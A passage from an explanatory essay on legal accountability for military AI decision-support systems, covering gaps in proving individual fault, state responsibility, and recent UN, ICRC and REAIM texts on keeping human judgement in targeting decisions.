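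The gap is therefore mainly the difficulty of proving individual fault, rather than a lack of duties. State responsibility partly fills it, since families can claim compensation without anyone identifying the guilty officer, but states rarely pay willingly. An armed force could narrow it further by making one named officer responsible for the error rate of the whole process, from threshold to approval. She would have to know both that 10% of the list is wrong and that reviewers are spending 20 seconds on it, so she couldn't claim to have relied on somebody else's check.

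### International texts on decision support

Recent international texts favour human responsibility but leave most of the details to governments. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and asked for states' views on uses other than autonomous weapons. The secretary-general reported those views in 2025, and a further resolution that December arranged talks in Geneva for 2026. In its 2025 submission, the ICRC argued that decision-support systems should support rather than replace the human judgements the law requires, and warned about speed and automation bias. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Spain in February 2026, produced a non-binding document that calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed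 it, and the United States and China did not.
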